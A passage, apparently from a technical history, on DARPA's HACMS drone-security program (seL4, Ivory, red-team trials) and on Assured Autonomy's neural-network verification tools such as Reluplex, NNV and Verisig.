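On the Little Bird, the team used AGREE to check a protocol that lets several ground stations share one drone. Each station has a level of authority. For instance, a station that may only steer the camera must not be able to set a new route. AGREE could show that the components would together enforce this rule if each one met its contract. The engineers had to use other methods, including ordinary testing, to check whether each component did.

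A second tool, Resolute, generated assurance cases from the same AADL model. It could trace every path from the radio to the motors and check that each went through decryption. When someone changed the model, Resolute rebuilt the assurance case, so it could not fall out of date the way paper ones do.

The components themselves needed code without the usual security holes. A program in C, the standard language for this work, can write past the end of an array into neighboring memory, and attackers use such errors to run their own instructions. Galois created a language called Ivory that rules these errors out. Arrays have fixed lengths, programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses, every pointer refers to something, and unsafe conversions between data types do not compile. Ivory programs compile to ordinary C. The team rewrote all of the quadcopter's flight control software in Ivory,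 along with critical parts of the Little Bird's control and communication software. A programmer can still write the wrong formula for a turn in Ivory, so its guarantee is much weaker than seL4's full proof.

The last step was to assemble the system automatically, because engineers connecting the programs by hand could accidentally add a connection that the verified model didn't have. A tool called Trusted Build generated the connecting code, task priorities and operating-system settings directly from the AADL model. On seL4, a system of this size has tens of thousands of permissions to set up. The CAmkES framework generated them together with an Isabelle proof that they allow only the connections in the design.

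This chain had gaps. Most of Trusted Build was unverified. The proof for the program that sets up permissions when the computer starts covered a precise model of the program, not its code. The proofs about the generated communication code covered only one of several kinds of connection.

### What seL4's proofs cover

seL4 controls access with capabilities, an idea from the 1960s that PSOS also used. A program can use a piece of memory, a device or a communication channel only if it holds a capability for it.

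*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) proves the central theorem, functional correctness, for 8,700 lines of C by connecting three descriptions of the kernel. The first is an abstract specification, which describes what each operation does but not how. The second adds the data structures and algorithms, and the third is the C code. The proof shows that the second description allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the second description can do. Any property proved about all behaviors of the specification in a standard logic for programs therefore also holds for the code.

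The team spent most of its effort on invariants, which are statements that must remain true while the kernel runs. For example, the kernel keeps waiting programs in a list whose entries point both forward and back, and the invariant is that these pointers always match. The team had to prove this for the code that edits the list and for any other code that might accidentally damage it. About 80% of the properties in the proof concerned preserving invariants. The designers therefore simplified the kernel wherever they could without slowing it, and wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell that operating-system developers could run and the proof assistant could process.

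Later proofs added security properties and reduced the assumptions:

| Property | What it states |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does only what the specification allows |
| Authority confinement | No component can ever gain more access than the policy gives it |
| Integrity | No component can change data that the policy does not let it change |
| Confidentiality | No component can learn about another without permission, apart from what it can infer from timing |
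| Binary correctness | The machine code does what the C code does, so nobody has to trust the compiler |

These results do not hold for every version of the kernel. In 2018, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* listed all of them only for ARMv7, a common processor design. For ARMv7 with hypervisor extensions, which help a processor host a second operating system such as Linux, it listed only functional correctness.

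The proofs also assume that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct and that the kernel manages the processor's caches properly. They further assume that any device able to write to memory without going through the processor behaves correctly, because it could otherwise overwrite the kernel.

Fisher and colleagues report that it took two person-years to design and write the kernel, 11 to prove it correct, and nine to develop tools and methods. Leaving out the work on tools and methods, that comes to three or four lines of code per person per working day, about a tenth of the rate on Tokeneer, where Praxis proved much less about each line. Counts of the proof's length range from 200,000 to 480,000 lines, probably because the developers kept adding to it and people counted differently. The Australian group, Trustworthy Systems, put the total at about 25 person-years and thought that doing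 it again would take fewer than 10.

Verifying a kernel takes a lot of work. The CompCert compiler took only three person-years, and the program managers suggest two reasons for the difference. A compiler's correct behavior is easy to state, since its output must behave as its input does, whereas a kernel's takes a long document to describe. A compiler also works in separate stages that people can verify one at a time, while the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

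The cost looks better when compared with other high-assurance software. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post from the seL4 side, cites an estimate of roughly $1,000 per line for a commercial high-assurance kernel, including certification. The post puts seL4's cost well below that, at two to three times that of ordinary software. Verification had little effect on speed, with a standard one-way message between programs taking 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on a comparable unverified kernel.

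More than 15 years of use have tested the theorem well. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, people have found defects in configurations without proofs, such as the multicore version, and small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the startup code. The developers have an interest in the result, but the code is public, and they list the defects found outside the proof.

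### A malicious camera

The camera was the obvious weak point on both aircraft because it needed a full Linux system and commercial drivers that nobody was going to verify. McKenna (2017), in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, describes how the red team took over the unprotected quadcopter. The team entered over an open Wi-Fi link, used a memory flaw in the camera software to reach the drone's encryption keys, and overwrote them with its own. The drone then accepted commands from the red team's ground station and ignored its owner's.

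The redesigned quadcopter had two computers. The flight computer kept it stable and drove the motors, while the mission computer ran seL4 and handled the camera and radio. The mission computer ran its camera software and Wi-Fi inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. A separate component held the keys and checked messages, and another operated the link to the flight computer.

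The camera has permission to change something in the crypto component, and the crypto component has permission to change something in the link, but the camera has no such permission for the link. Integrity means that one component can directly change another only with permission, and authority confinement means that no new permissions of this kind can arise. The camera can therefore affect the link only through the crypto component, and it can affect the crypto component only by delivering a message to a mailbox.

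Now suppose an attacker has complete control of the camera's Linux system:

1. The attacker tries to read or replace the keys. They are in the crypto component's memory, and the camera partition has no capability for that memory, so the kernel refuses.
2. The attacker tries to send a command straight to the flight computer and finds no channel to the link. Taking over Linux doesn't help, because Linux has no special power over the kernel beneath it.
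3. The attacker sends the crypto component a malformed message in the hope of corrupting its memory. The component is written in Ivory, which excludes that kind of error.
4. The attacker sends a well-formed but forged command. The crypto component should reject it because it lacks a valid authentication code.
5. The attacker crashes Linux. The drone loses its camera until the virtual machine restarts, and keeps flying.

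The kernel's theorems rule out the first two attempts. Stopping the third depends on Ivory and its compiler. For the fourth, the engineers assumed that the cryptography was strong and that the component used it correctly. They also acknowledge in their article that the link between the theorems and the security analysis of the whole system remained informal.

DARPA's account makes a slightly stronger claim, that attackers inside the camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. But the quadcopter's mission computer hosted Linux, which suggests it ran seL4 with hypervisor extensions, a configuration the published security proofs did not yet cover. The Little Bird's original mission computer had an x86 processor, which the engineers' article lists as able to run seL4 but not as having a current proof. If Boeing kept that processor, the evidence for the helicopter's kernel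 was its design and its close relation to a verified version, which is good evidence but weaker than a proof of the version used in flight.

Boeing converted the Little Bird in steps, an approach that John Launchbury, one of the program managers, called a "seismic retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. Engineers first moved the existing mission software, 87,000 lines of C++, into a single virtual machine on seL4. This step alone gave no protection, because an intruder could still reach everything inside the virtual machine. The engineers then split the software among several virtual machines with limited connections between them. Finally, they rewrote the most sensitive parts to run directly on seL4 and left the camera in its own compartment. This procedure was perhaps the most useful result of HACMS for the Defense Department, which has a lot of old software,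 because it did not require verifying the old code.

### The trials

At the end of the first phase, after 16 months, the air team handed over a rebuilt quadcopter called the SMACCMCopter. It had about 80,000 lines of what the program called high-assurance code, most of it protected against memory errors but not proved to do its job correctly. It could hold its height and direction, though only about 80% of the original's GPS navigation was working. The team had proved three things about the whole system:

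- Its software was memory-safe.
- It dropped every message that was malformed or not authenticated.
- Every valid message that reached the drone would eventually reach the motor controller.

The red team had six weeks to disrupt the drone by radio, again with all the source code, and failed.

The test in the second phase was harder. The mission computers of both aircraft now ran seL4, and the Little Bird flew with it in July 2015, 18 months ahead of plan. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The red team again had six weeks to attack remotely, but this time it also received root access (full administrator rights) inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. Fisher said in a talk for Big Think that the attackers could do no more than crash their own partition, which the helicopter then restarted. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside while it was flying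 and wrecked the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

Fisher told Quanta Magazine that the result was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check" (*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*). An attack could have exposed a false assumption or a badly configured connection, which the proof would have missed. Six weeks with the source code and root access is a serious test. But the red team described in the program's papers was a "friendly adversary" that helped the builders find and fix problems as they went, and its failure shows only that one capable group could not succeed in that time.

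In February 2017 the program attacked the Little Bird from on board while it was flying near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. In the first attack, a device plugged in during maintenance carried a virus into the software that records flight data. On the original system the virus could spread to the camera and make it fold away, which would end a mission that depended on it, but on the new system it could not leave the data recorder's partition. A second attack, using malicious software hidden in the camera, failed to divert the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace.

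By then the Little Bird also had a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The developers had proved the geofence software functionally correct, and seL4 kept other programs from altering it. The geofence limited the damage an unforeseen attack or bug could do.

DARPA and the engineers disagree about who was aboard. In DARPA's account, two test pilots were at the controls during the attack and said they couldn't tell the difference. In the engineers' article, there was one safety pilot, required by the Federal Aviation Administration, who did not touch the controls. The engineers' version is probably right, since they worked on the project and give the month, the place and the reason for the pilot's presence. DARPA seems to have merged this flight with the earlier one, for which Fisher and colleagues also mention one safety pilot, who noticed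 no change. The helicopter's two seats may have caused the confusion. In all the accounts, a person was on board during the attack, and the attack failed.

The program ended with a demonstration in Sterling, Virginia, in April 2017. In its final report, the red team said it had found no memory corruption and no breach of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service.

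On August 6, 2021, DARPA let outsiders try to hack the SMACCMCopter at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Visitors could do as they liked with the camera software, but nobody got from there to the controls, according to Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. For safety, DARPA had disabled the drone's ability to fly. The convention was a much weaker test than the six-week attempt by a professional team that had attended the design meetings, though it brought new people to the problem, and a determined visitor could have prepared because the code had been public for years.

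### Outside the proof

DARPA still writes that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". No published result contradicts this, though the vehicles were research prototypes that few people have had the chance to attack. Fisher's claim at the time was narrower. In AFCEA's *DARPA Unveils Hack-Proof Drone, Bomb Bot*, she described such systems as "provably invulnerable to large classes of attacks", though these do not include several important classes.

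The Little Bird's flight computer ran VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system, because verified alternatives did not suit its hardware. The engineers accepted this because outside traffic could reach the flight computer only through the mission computer. That is a reasonable design, but it makes the mission computer's checks more important, since an attacker who got past them would reach an unverified system.

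The guarantee never covered hardware, so a faulty chip or a cosmic ray can void it. A camera with direct access to memory is a more practical concern, because its driver might bypass the kernel's separation. Designers can block this with a hardware unit that restricts which memory each device may use, but they have to include it and configure it properly.

The confidentiality proof does not cover timing. A program in the camera partition might measure how long its own memory accesses take and so learn something about the keys another partition is using. Stolen keys would defeat the rest of the design, because the drone accepts commands from anyone who has them.

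The proofs also do not establish that sensor readings are accurate. A false GPS signal would not violate any of the three properties that the team proved about the quadcopter. The Little Bird could also navigate by camera, locking on to a point on the ground and circling it. Malicious camera software cannot issue commands, but it can report the wrong point. The mission software validates the camera's data, which should catch absurd values, but a plausible false position is much harder to recognize. The geofence would still limit where the helicopter could go if the helicopter's own position data was correct.

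The largest omission was deliberate. The air team treated every command from an authorized user as legitimate because it thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what an operator may do with a military drone. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, examine what happens when the operator is hostile or someone has taken over the ground station. A "stealthy attack" in their sense uses only valid, authenticated commands. They studied two popular autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, which accept commands in a common protocol called MAVLink, and give three examples:

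- An attacker opens the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot's manual says that this should not happen, but earlier researchers found that the software did not enforce the rule.
- An attacker changes settings that control how the drone tilts. PX4 allows a maximum tilt rate of up to 1,800 degrees per second. With certain other settings high, 221 degrees per second was enough to cause a crash, although each setting was within its own permitted range.
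- An attacker sends more route points than announced. In a reported incident with no attacker involved, a drone kept leftover points from a failed upload and began to follow the old mission during the new one.

The HACMS design would let such commands through because they are well formed and correctly authenticated. The drone would still meet its specification while damaging itself. Amorim and colleagues showed that authentication and isolation are not enough when the protocol permits dangerous commands. They did not attack the SMACCMCopter, which had different flight software, so they have not shown that these particular commands would bring it down.

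Their remedy keeps seL4's separation and adds a runtime monitor called DATUM, which checks each command against rules before the autopilot receives it. Separation alone would still let a hostile ground station send harmful commands, but without it an attacker who controls a network driver could route commands around the monitor. In simulation, the monitor detected all three attacks. The delay on PX4 messages rose from about 1 millisecond to 6.7 milliseconds with separation alone and 6.9 with the monitor added, but the drone remained controllable. The researchers attribute the increase mostly to an inefficient way of passing data between partitions.

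The researchers chose the three attacks before they wrote the rules, so the perfect score is little evidence that the monitor would stop attacks nobody has thought of. One of their own examples shows how hard the rules are to write. To prevent the tilt crash, they suggest capping the maximum tilt rate at the product of three other settings, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. One of those settings is zero by default, so the cap would be zero whatever the weights, and the monitor would refuse every positive tilt rate on a drone with factory settings. The cap also rises with the three settings, although the crash happened when settings were high.

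A rule that works for most flights can still block the right action in an unusual situation. Amorim and colleagues mention a skilled operator who opens the parachute early to slow the drone and avoid a head-on collision. A monitor that enforces the manual would block that command too, so engineers can adjust the rules to suit their operators.

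## Assured Autonomy and the verification of neural networks in control loops

The HACMS proofs all concerned software that people had written and that did not change in flight. The vehicles the military services wanted next would contain neural networks, some of which might keep learning in service. In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program for such vehicles, with Sandeep Neema as program manager (DARPA, 2017).

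One way to judge a driverless vehicle is to compare its accident rate with that of human drivers. DARPA's briefing for bidders cited a RAND Corporation estimate that this would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion. Simulation reduces the driving needed, but DARPA thought it gave very little confidence about rare disasters. In the briefing's example, engineers could already assure a car's electronic brake when a driver operates it, but not when it operates by itself after a neural network detects an obstacle.

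DARPA therefore asked for what it called "continual assurance". Developers would assure a vehicle provisionally when they designed it, and software would keep checking and updating that assurance as the vehicle and its surroundings changed. For example, a proof for the survey drone that assumed a bound on the camera network's error would be "conditional evidence", useful only while a monitor found no violation of that bound.

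The program had four technical areas:

- **Design for assurance:** tools to model, verify and test systems that contain learned components.
- **Assurance monitoring and control:** algorithms that learn within safety limits, and monitors that enforce those limits or detect data unlike the training data.
- **Dynamic assurance:** assurance cases that a computer can re-evaluate during operation.
- **Integration and experimentation:** vehicles, simulators and challenge problems on which to try the tools. An organization chosen for this area could not also work on the other three.

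The briefing gave these targets:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system verified | 10+ dimensions, no learned components | 20 dimensions, 1–2 learned components | 40 dimensions, 2–4 | 100 dimensions, 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in an assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

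A dimension here is one of the numbers that describe the system's state, such as its speed. DARPA labeled the table as illustrative and asked bidders to propose their own measures. All four rows concern the scope of the methods or the resources they require, and none sets a safety level for the vehicle.

The contract database HigherGov records 34 bids and a contract worth up to $12.6 million for HRL, which had led the HACMS ground team. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), HRL worked with the Army on a ground vehicle. Boeing supplied an aircraft for teams that included the University of California, Berkeley, and Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins. Northrop Grumman worked on an underwater vehicle with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania. Collins Aerospace partnered with Stanford University, the Kestrel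 Institute and the University of Minnesota. Galois led another team, which included four universities, and planned to train networks to be provably correct from the start, according to Galois' *Assured Learning*.

### The verification problem

A trained network is a fixed function *f* from inputs to outputs. Let *X* be the set of inputs that matter and *Y* the set of safe outputs. The verification problem is to decide whether *f*(*x*) is in *Y* for every *x* in *X*. Many tools look for a counterexample, an *x* in *X* for which *f*(*x*) is outside *Y*.

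Neural networks are hard to verify because of their activation functions. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies an activation function to the result. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). The weighted sums are linear and easy to analyze, but each ReLU puts a bend in the function the network computes.

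Here is a network with two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1), for *x* from 0 to 2.

Suppose we want to prove that *y* is at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the lowest and highest values of each quantity. The first term is between 0 and 2 and the second is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. It allows the first term to be 2 while the second is 0, which can't happen because both depend on the same *x*.

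The remedy is to split the problem at *x* = 1, where the second ReLU bends:

- From 0 to 1, the second term is 0, so *y* = *x*, which is between 0 and 1.
- From 1 to 2, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, so *y* = *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds. The split works because the function is linear on each side of the bend and *x* cancels. Plain intervals still give 0 to 2 on the right-hand side. They can prove the property only after another cut at 1.5, and the number of pieces grows quickly when there are several inputs.

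A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. Interval analysis is sound but often can't give an answer. A complete method always gives one eventually, but it may take a very long time. A network with *n* ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which for 300 ReLUs is about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, in scheduling, logic and other fields. Practical tools rely on being able to skip most of the combinations.

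### Exact search: Reluplex and Marabou

Katz and colleagues at Stanford aimed their work at ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its logic was a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which might not fit in certified avionics hardware, so developers built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks taking up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude band determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated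 encounters, which could not rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first lets them disagree. In the small example, write *p* for *x* − 1 and *q* for ReLU(*p*). The first ReLU never changes anything because *x* is not negative, so *y* = *x* − *q*. The search for a counterexample, with *y* at least 1.5, could go like this:

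1. The linear solver requires only that *q* not be negative. It finds *x* = 2, *p* = 1, *q* = 0 and *y* = 2.
2. The pair is inconsistent, since ReLU(1) is 1. Raising *q* to 1 lowers *y* to 1, which is too low. Lowering *p* to 0 makes *x* equal to 1, and *y* is again 1.
3. After several failed repairs (five, in the Stanford program) Reluplex splits the problem. If *p* is at most 0, then *q* = 0 and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *p* is at least 0, then *q* = *x* − 1 and *y* = 1.
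4. Both branches contradict the requirement, so no counterexample exists.

The method is sound because the solver's algebra never adds or loses a solution and each split covers both possibilities. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists. A counterexample is even easier to trust, because anyone can check it by running the network on that input.

Splitting makes the method slow, since each split can double the remaining work. Reluplex avoids many splits by tightening the bounds on each variable as it runs. If the bounds show that the input to a ReLU is always positive, that ReLU needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs.

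The best general-purpose solver solved only three of eight simple problems on these networks, with four hours allowed for each. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any one. Realistic properties took much longer. One required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, in about 110 hours altogether, and ran out of time on the other four.

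Some checks failed. One network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. In another check, 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers later decided this was acceptable because the networks favor repeating the previous advisory. They may well have been right, but De Millo and colleagues had warned in 1979 about developers who adjust a specification after a program fails it.

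The Stanford results do not strictly meet the standard of a proof assistant. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it passed one millionth, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

DARPA did not fund Reluplex, as the paper appeared in February 2017, before the program began, and credits a grant from Intel. Reluplex's successor, Marabou, began as a complete rewrite with its own linear solver, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). Marabou was probably at least partly a product of the program, because Stanford developed it while on the Collins team, which lists new verification methods for learned components among its DARPA-supported work.

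### Set propagation: NNV and star sets

Vanderbilt's tool, NNV, pushes the whole set of inputs through the network one layer at a time and then checks whether the resulting set touches anything unsafe. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, describe several ways of representing the sets. The one they favor is the star set, which consists of all points of the form

*c* + α₁*v*₁ + … + αₘ*v*ₘ,

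where *c* and the *v*'s are fixed vectors and the α's are variables that satisfy linear constraints. A weighted sum changes only *c* and the *v*'s, so linear layers are cheap.

In the small example, the set needs one variable, α, between 0 and 2, with *x* = α. The second ReLU receives α − 1, which can have either sign, so the exact method splits the star. For α up to 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and *y* = α. For larger α, it outputs α − 1 and *y* = α − (α − 1) = 1. The star preserves the dependence of both terms on the same α, which interval arithmetic loses.

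The approximate method encloses the bent line of the ReLU in a triangle instead of splitting. It requires *q* to be at least 0, at least *x* − 1 and at most *x*/2. The triangle includes some impossible points, such as *x* = 1 with *q* = 0.5, but it also includes every possible one. A zonotope, a kind of set that takes less computation, replaces the triangle with a larger parallelogram.

| Method | Range computed for *y* | Proves *y* ≤ 1.5? |
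|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | No |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.5 | Yes, with nothing to spare |
| Approximate star | 0 to 1 | Yes |
| Exact star | 0 to 1 | Yes |

All four methods are sound because the set they compute at each layer contains every output the layer can produce. If the final set avoids the unsafe region, the network's actual outputs do too. If an approximate method's set overlaps that region, the network may be unsafe or the set may just be too large, so NNV runs simulations to search for a real counterexample. The exact method can return every unsafe input, but the number of sets can double at each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative within a set, and computing them requires solving many small optimization problems.

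Tran and colleagues compared the tools on two ACAS Xu properties. Both require that a network never output "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead, and each is true for 42 of the 45 networks. The times are totals for all 45, on a desktop computer using four cores.

| Method | Property 3: proved | Time | Property 4: proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 s | 42 | 11,880 s |
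| Marabou | 42 | 19,466 s | 42 | 8,470 s |
| ReluVal | 42 | 416 s | 42 | 27 s |
| NNV, exact star | 42 | 1,371 s | 42 | 470 s |
| NNV, approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Zonotope | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |

The exact star method was about 20 times as fast as Reluplex, though NNV probably benefited from the four cores because its algorithms run in parallel. ReluVal, an earlier tool that combines improved intervals with splitting of the input, was even faster on both properties. Splitting works well on ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs, compared with thousands for an image.

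Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes this kind of reachability analysis as one of three parts of the university's Assured Autonomy project and lists Taylor Johnson, one of NNV's developers, as an investigator. DARPA therefore funded Vanderbilt's verification work during these years. That work built on earlier research that used star sets to analyze large linear systems.

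### A network as a dynamical system: Verisig

The University of Pennsylvania's tool, Verisig, handles networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). It can't take the ReLU example above. A sigmoid has no bends at which to split, but Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, noticed that it is the solution of a simple differential equation. Define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*), where *t* is an artificial time. Then:

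- *g* starts at σ(0) = 0.5;
- it changes at the rate *z* · *g* · (1 − *g*);
- at *t* = 1 it equals σ(*z*).

For *z* = 2, a quantity that starts at 0.5 and follows this rule reaches 0.881, which is σ(2), after one unit of time. So a computer can evaluate a layer of the network by letting one such quantity per neuron evolve from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1. It then resets the clock, computes the weighted sums for the next layer, and repeats the process.

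A hybrid system alternates between continuous change and sudden jumps. Engineers already modeled vehicles this way, so Verisig translates the neural network into a hybrid system, joins it to a model of the vehicle, and passes both to an existing tool, Flow*, which computes a tube enclosing all possible paths. The translation is exact, and Flow*'s approximations only enlarge the tube, so the result is sound for the same reason as in NNV.

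Verisig's running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. A competing method based on integer programming was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Verisig is slow mainly when the vehicle can behave very differently from nearby starting points, because each tube then gets too wide and the user must split the starting set.

The standard test was Mountain Car, a simulation of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill. It has to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. The controller had two hidden layers of 16 units. Ivanov and colleagues divided the starting positions into 13 intervals, and for 12 of them proved that the car reaches the top within 112 steps and with a score of at least 90. Each proof took between 8 and 24 minutes. The proof failed for the last interval, at the far left, where they found a starting point with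 a score of 88. They suspected training had rarely started there.

*Verisig* also verified that a simulated quadrotor with a slightly larger controller stayed within 0.32 meters of its planned path for 30 steps, close enough to miss the obstacles. The paper acknowledges a DARPA contract through the Air Force Research Laboratory and money from the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, but Flow* predates the paper.

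### Closing the loop

Reluplex proves facts about one decision of a network. In a control loop, each decision moves the vehicle, and its new position becomes the network's next input. Closed-loop reachability analysis follows this cycle from a set of possible states. It computes every command the network could give and every state that could follow, then repeats this up to a chosen time horizon. The guarantee does not cover anything after that horizon.

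Slack is a bigger problem in a loop because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. Suppose a vehicle is between 0 and 1 meter off course and its controller corrects half the error at each step. After one step, the error is between 0 and 0.5 meters, but a method that treats the position and the correction as unrelated computes a range from −0.5 to 1. The computed range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it is about 58 meters wide, while the true error is below a millimeter. Star sets help because they express the position and the correction in the same variables, which preserves the relation between them.

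Tran and colleagues applied NNV to a simulated car with adaptive cruise control. A network with five layers of 20 ReLUs set the car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The car was traveling at 30 to 30.5 meters per second, about 60 meters behind another car, which suddenly braked. For the next 5 seconds, the gap between them had to stay above 10 meters plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. With a linear model of the cars, NNV proved that it would when the lead car started at 27 meters per second or more, and found violations at lower speeds. Each proof took about 10 seconds.

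The researchers then added a small friction term to the model, and the same controller became unsafe at every starting speed they tried. They found this surprising and attributed it to training on the linear model. The first proof was still valid, but only for a car without friction. The car and quadrotor models each had six state variables, while DARPA had suggested 20 for the end of Phase 1.

For ACAS Xu, the closed-loop question is whether aircraft that follow the advisories avoid each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes an attempt to prove that they do. The method rounds the network's inputs to a grid, so that the network behaves like a large table, and works backward from states in which the aircraft are too close. The attempt instead found many cases in which the original networks, without rounding, led to near mid-air collisions,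 even with perfect sensors and perfect maneuvers. The networks were therefore unsafe as a system, even though Reluplex had proved several sensible properties of them. None of those properties guaranteed that the aircraft would avoid each other, which Katz and colleagues had identified as a question for later work.

### The scale of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu run times are now out of date. Since 2020, researchers have compared their tools every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and 11 took part in 2026, with 13 tools. The 2026 contest still included ACAS Xu, but as one of the small benchmarks, with 186 problems and an average time limit of just under two minutes per problem. Reluplex had needed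 6,156 seconds for one of these networks in the comparison by Tran and colleagues.

The largest network in the contest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The 18 problems about VGGNet16 had an average time limit of 20 minutes. Vanderbilt had aimed to handle networks of this size in under an hour. The tools did not necessarily solve every problem about a network entered in the contest, and questions about image classifiers usually concern small changes to one picture.

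The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit by straight lines and chooses their slopes by optimization. In the small example, ReLU(*x* − 1) is at least *s*(*x* − 1) for any slope *s* between 0 and 1. So *y* is at most *x* − *s*(*x* − 1), which is at most 2 − *s* in this range. A slope of 0 gives a useless bound of 2, but the optimizer can raise the slope to 1 and get the exact answer without a split. When the best slopes aren't enough, the program splits the problem and bounds the pieces in parallel on a graphics processor.

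NNV came fifth. Researchers at Stony Brook University produced the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. *NNV3* (2026) extends NNV to new kinds of network. NNV now also has a statistical method, which gives only probabilistic guarantees, for networks too large for its exact methods.

Verifiers can have bugs too, and the contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Rounding is still a problem. In earlier years the judges accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both be marked correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly, but the result in cases very close to the boundary can still depend on how a computer rounds.

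Verification has progressed much more slowly for control than the record network sizes suggest. Two of the 2026 benchmarks concern mathematical certificates that a controlled system is stable or safe. Their networks have 275 to about 4,000 parameters, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network.

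## Assured Autonomy in operation: testing, monitors and assurance cases

TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy, estimates how far an aircraft taxiing along a runway is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. An ordinary handwritten controller uses the two estimates to steer. The network's input is a color image of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing, or 216,000 numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. TaxiNet has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters, according to *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020).

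Nobody could write a full specification for TaxiNet, for the same reason as with the survey drone's camera. Boeing instead required the whole aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline, but proving this would still have required a bound on the network's error. The researchers therefore searched simulations for failures, added monitors for the failures that remained, and used assurance cases to combine the evidence.

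### Searching simulations for failures

The search used two tools from the University of California, Berkeley. Scenic is a programming language for describing a range of scenes and how likely each is. VerifAI, which Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues introduced in *VERIFAI* (2019), picks scenes from such a description, runs each in a simulator and checks the outcome against a formal requirement.

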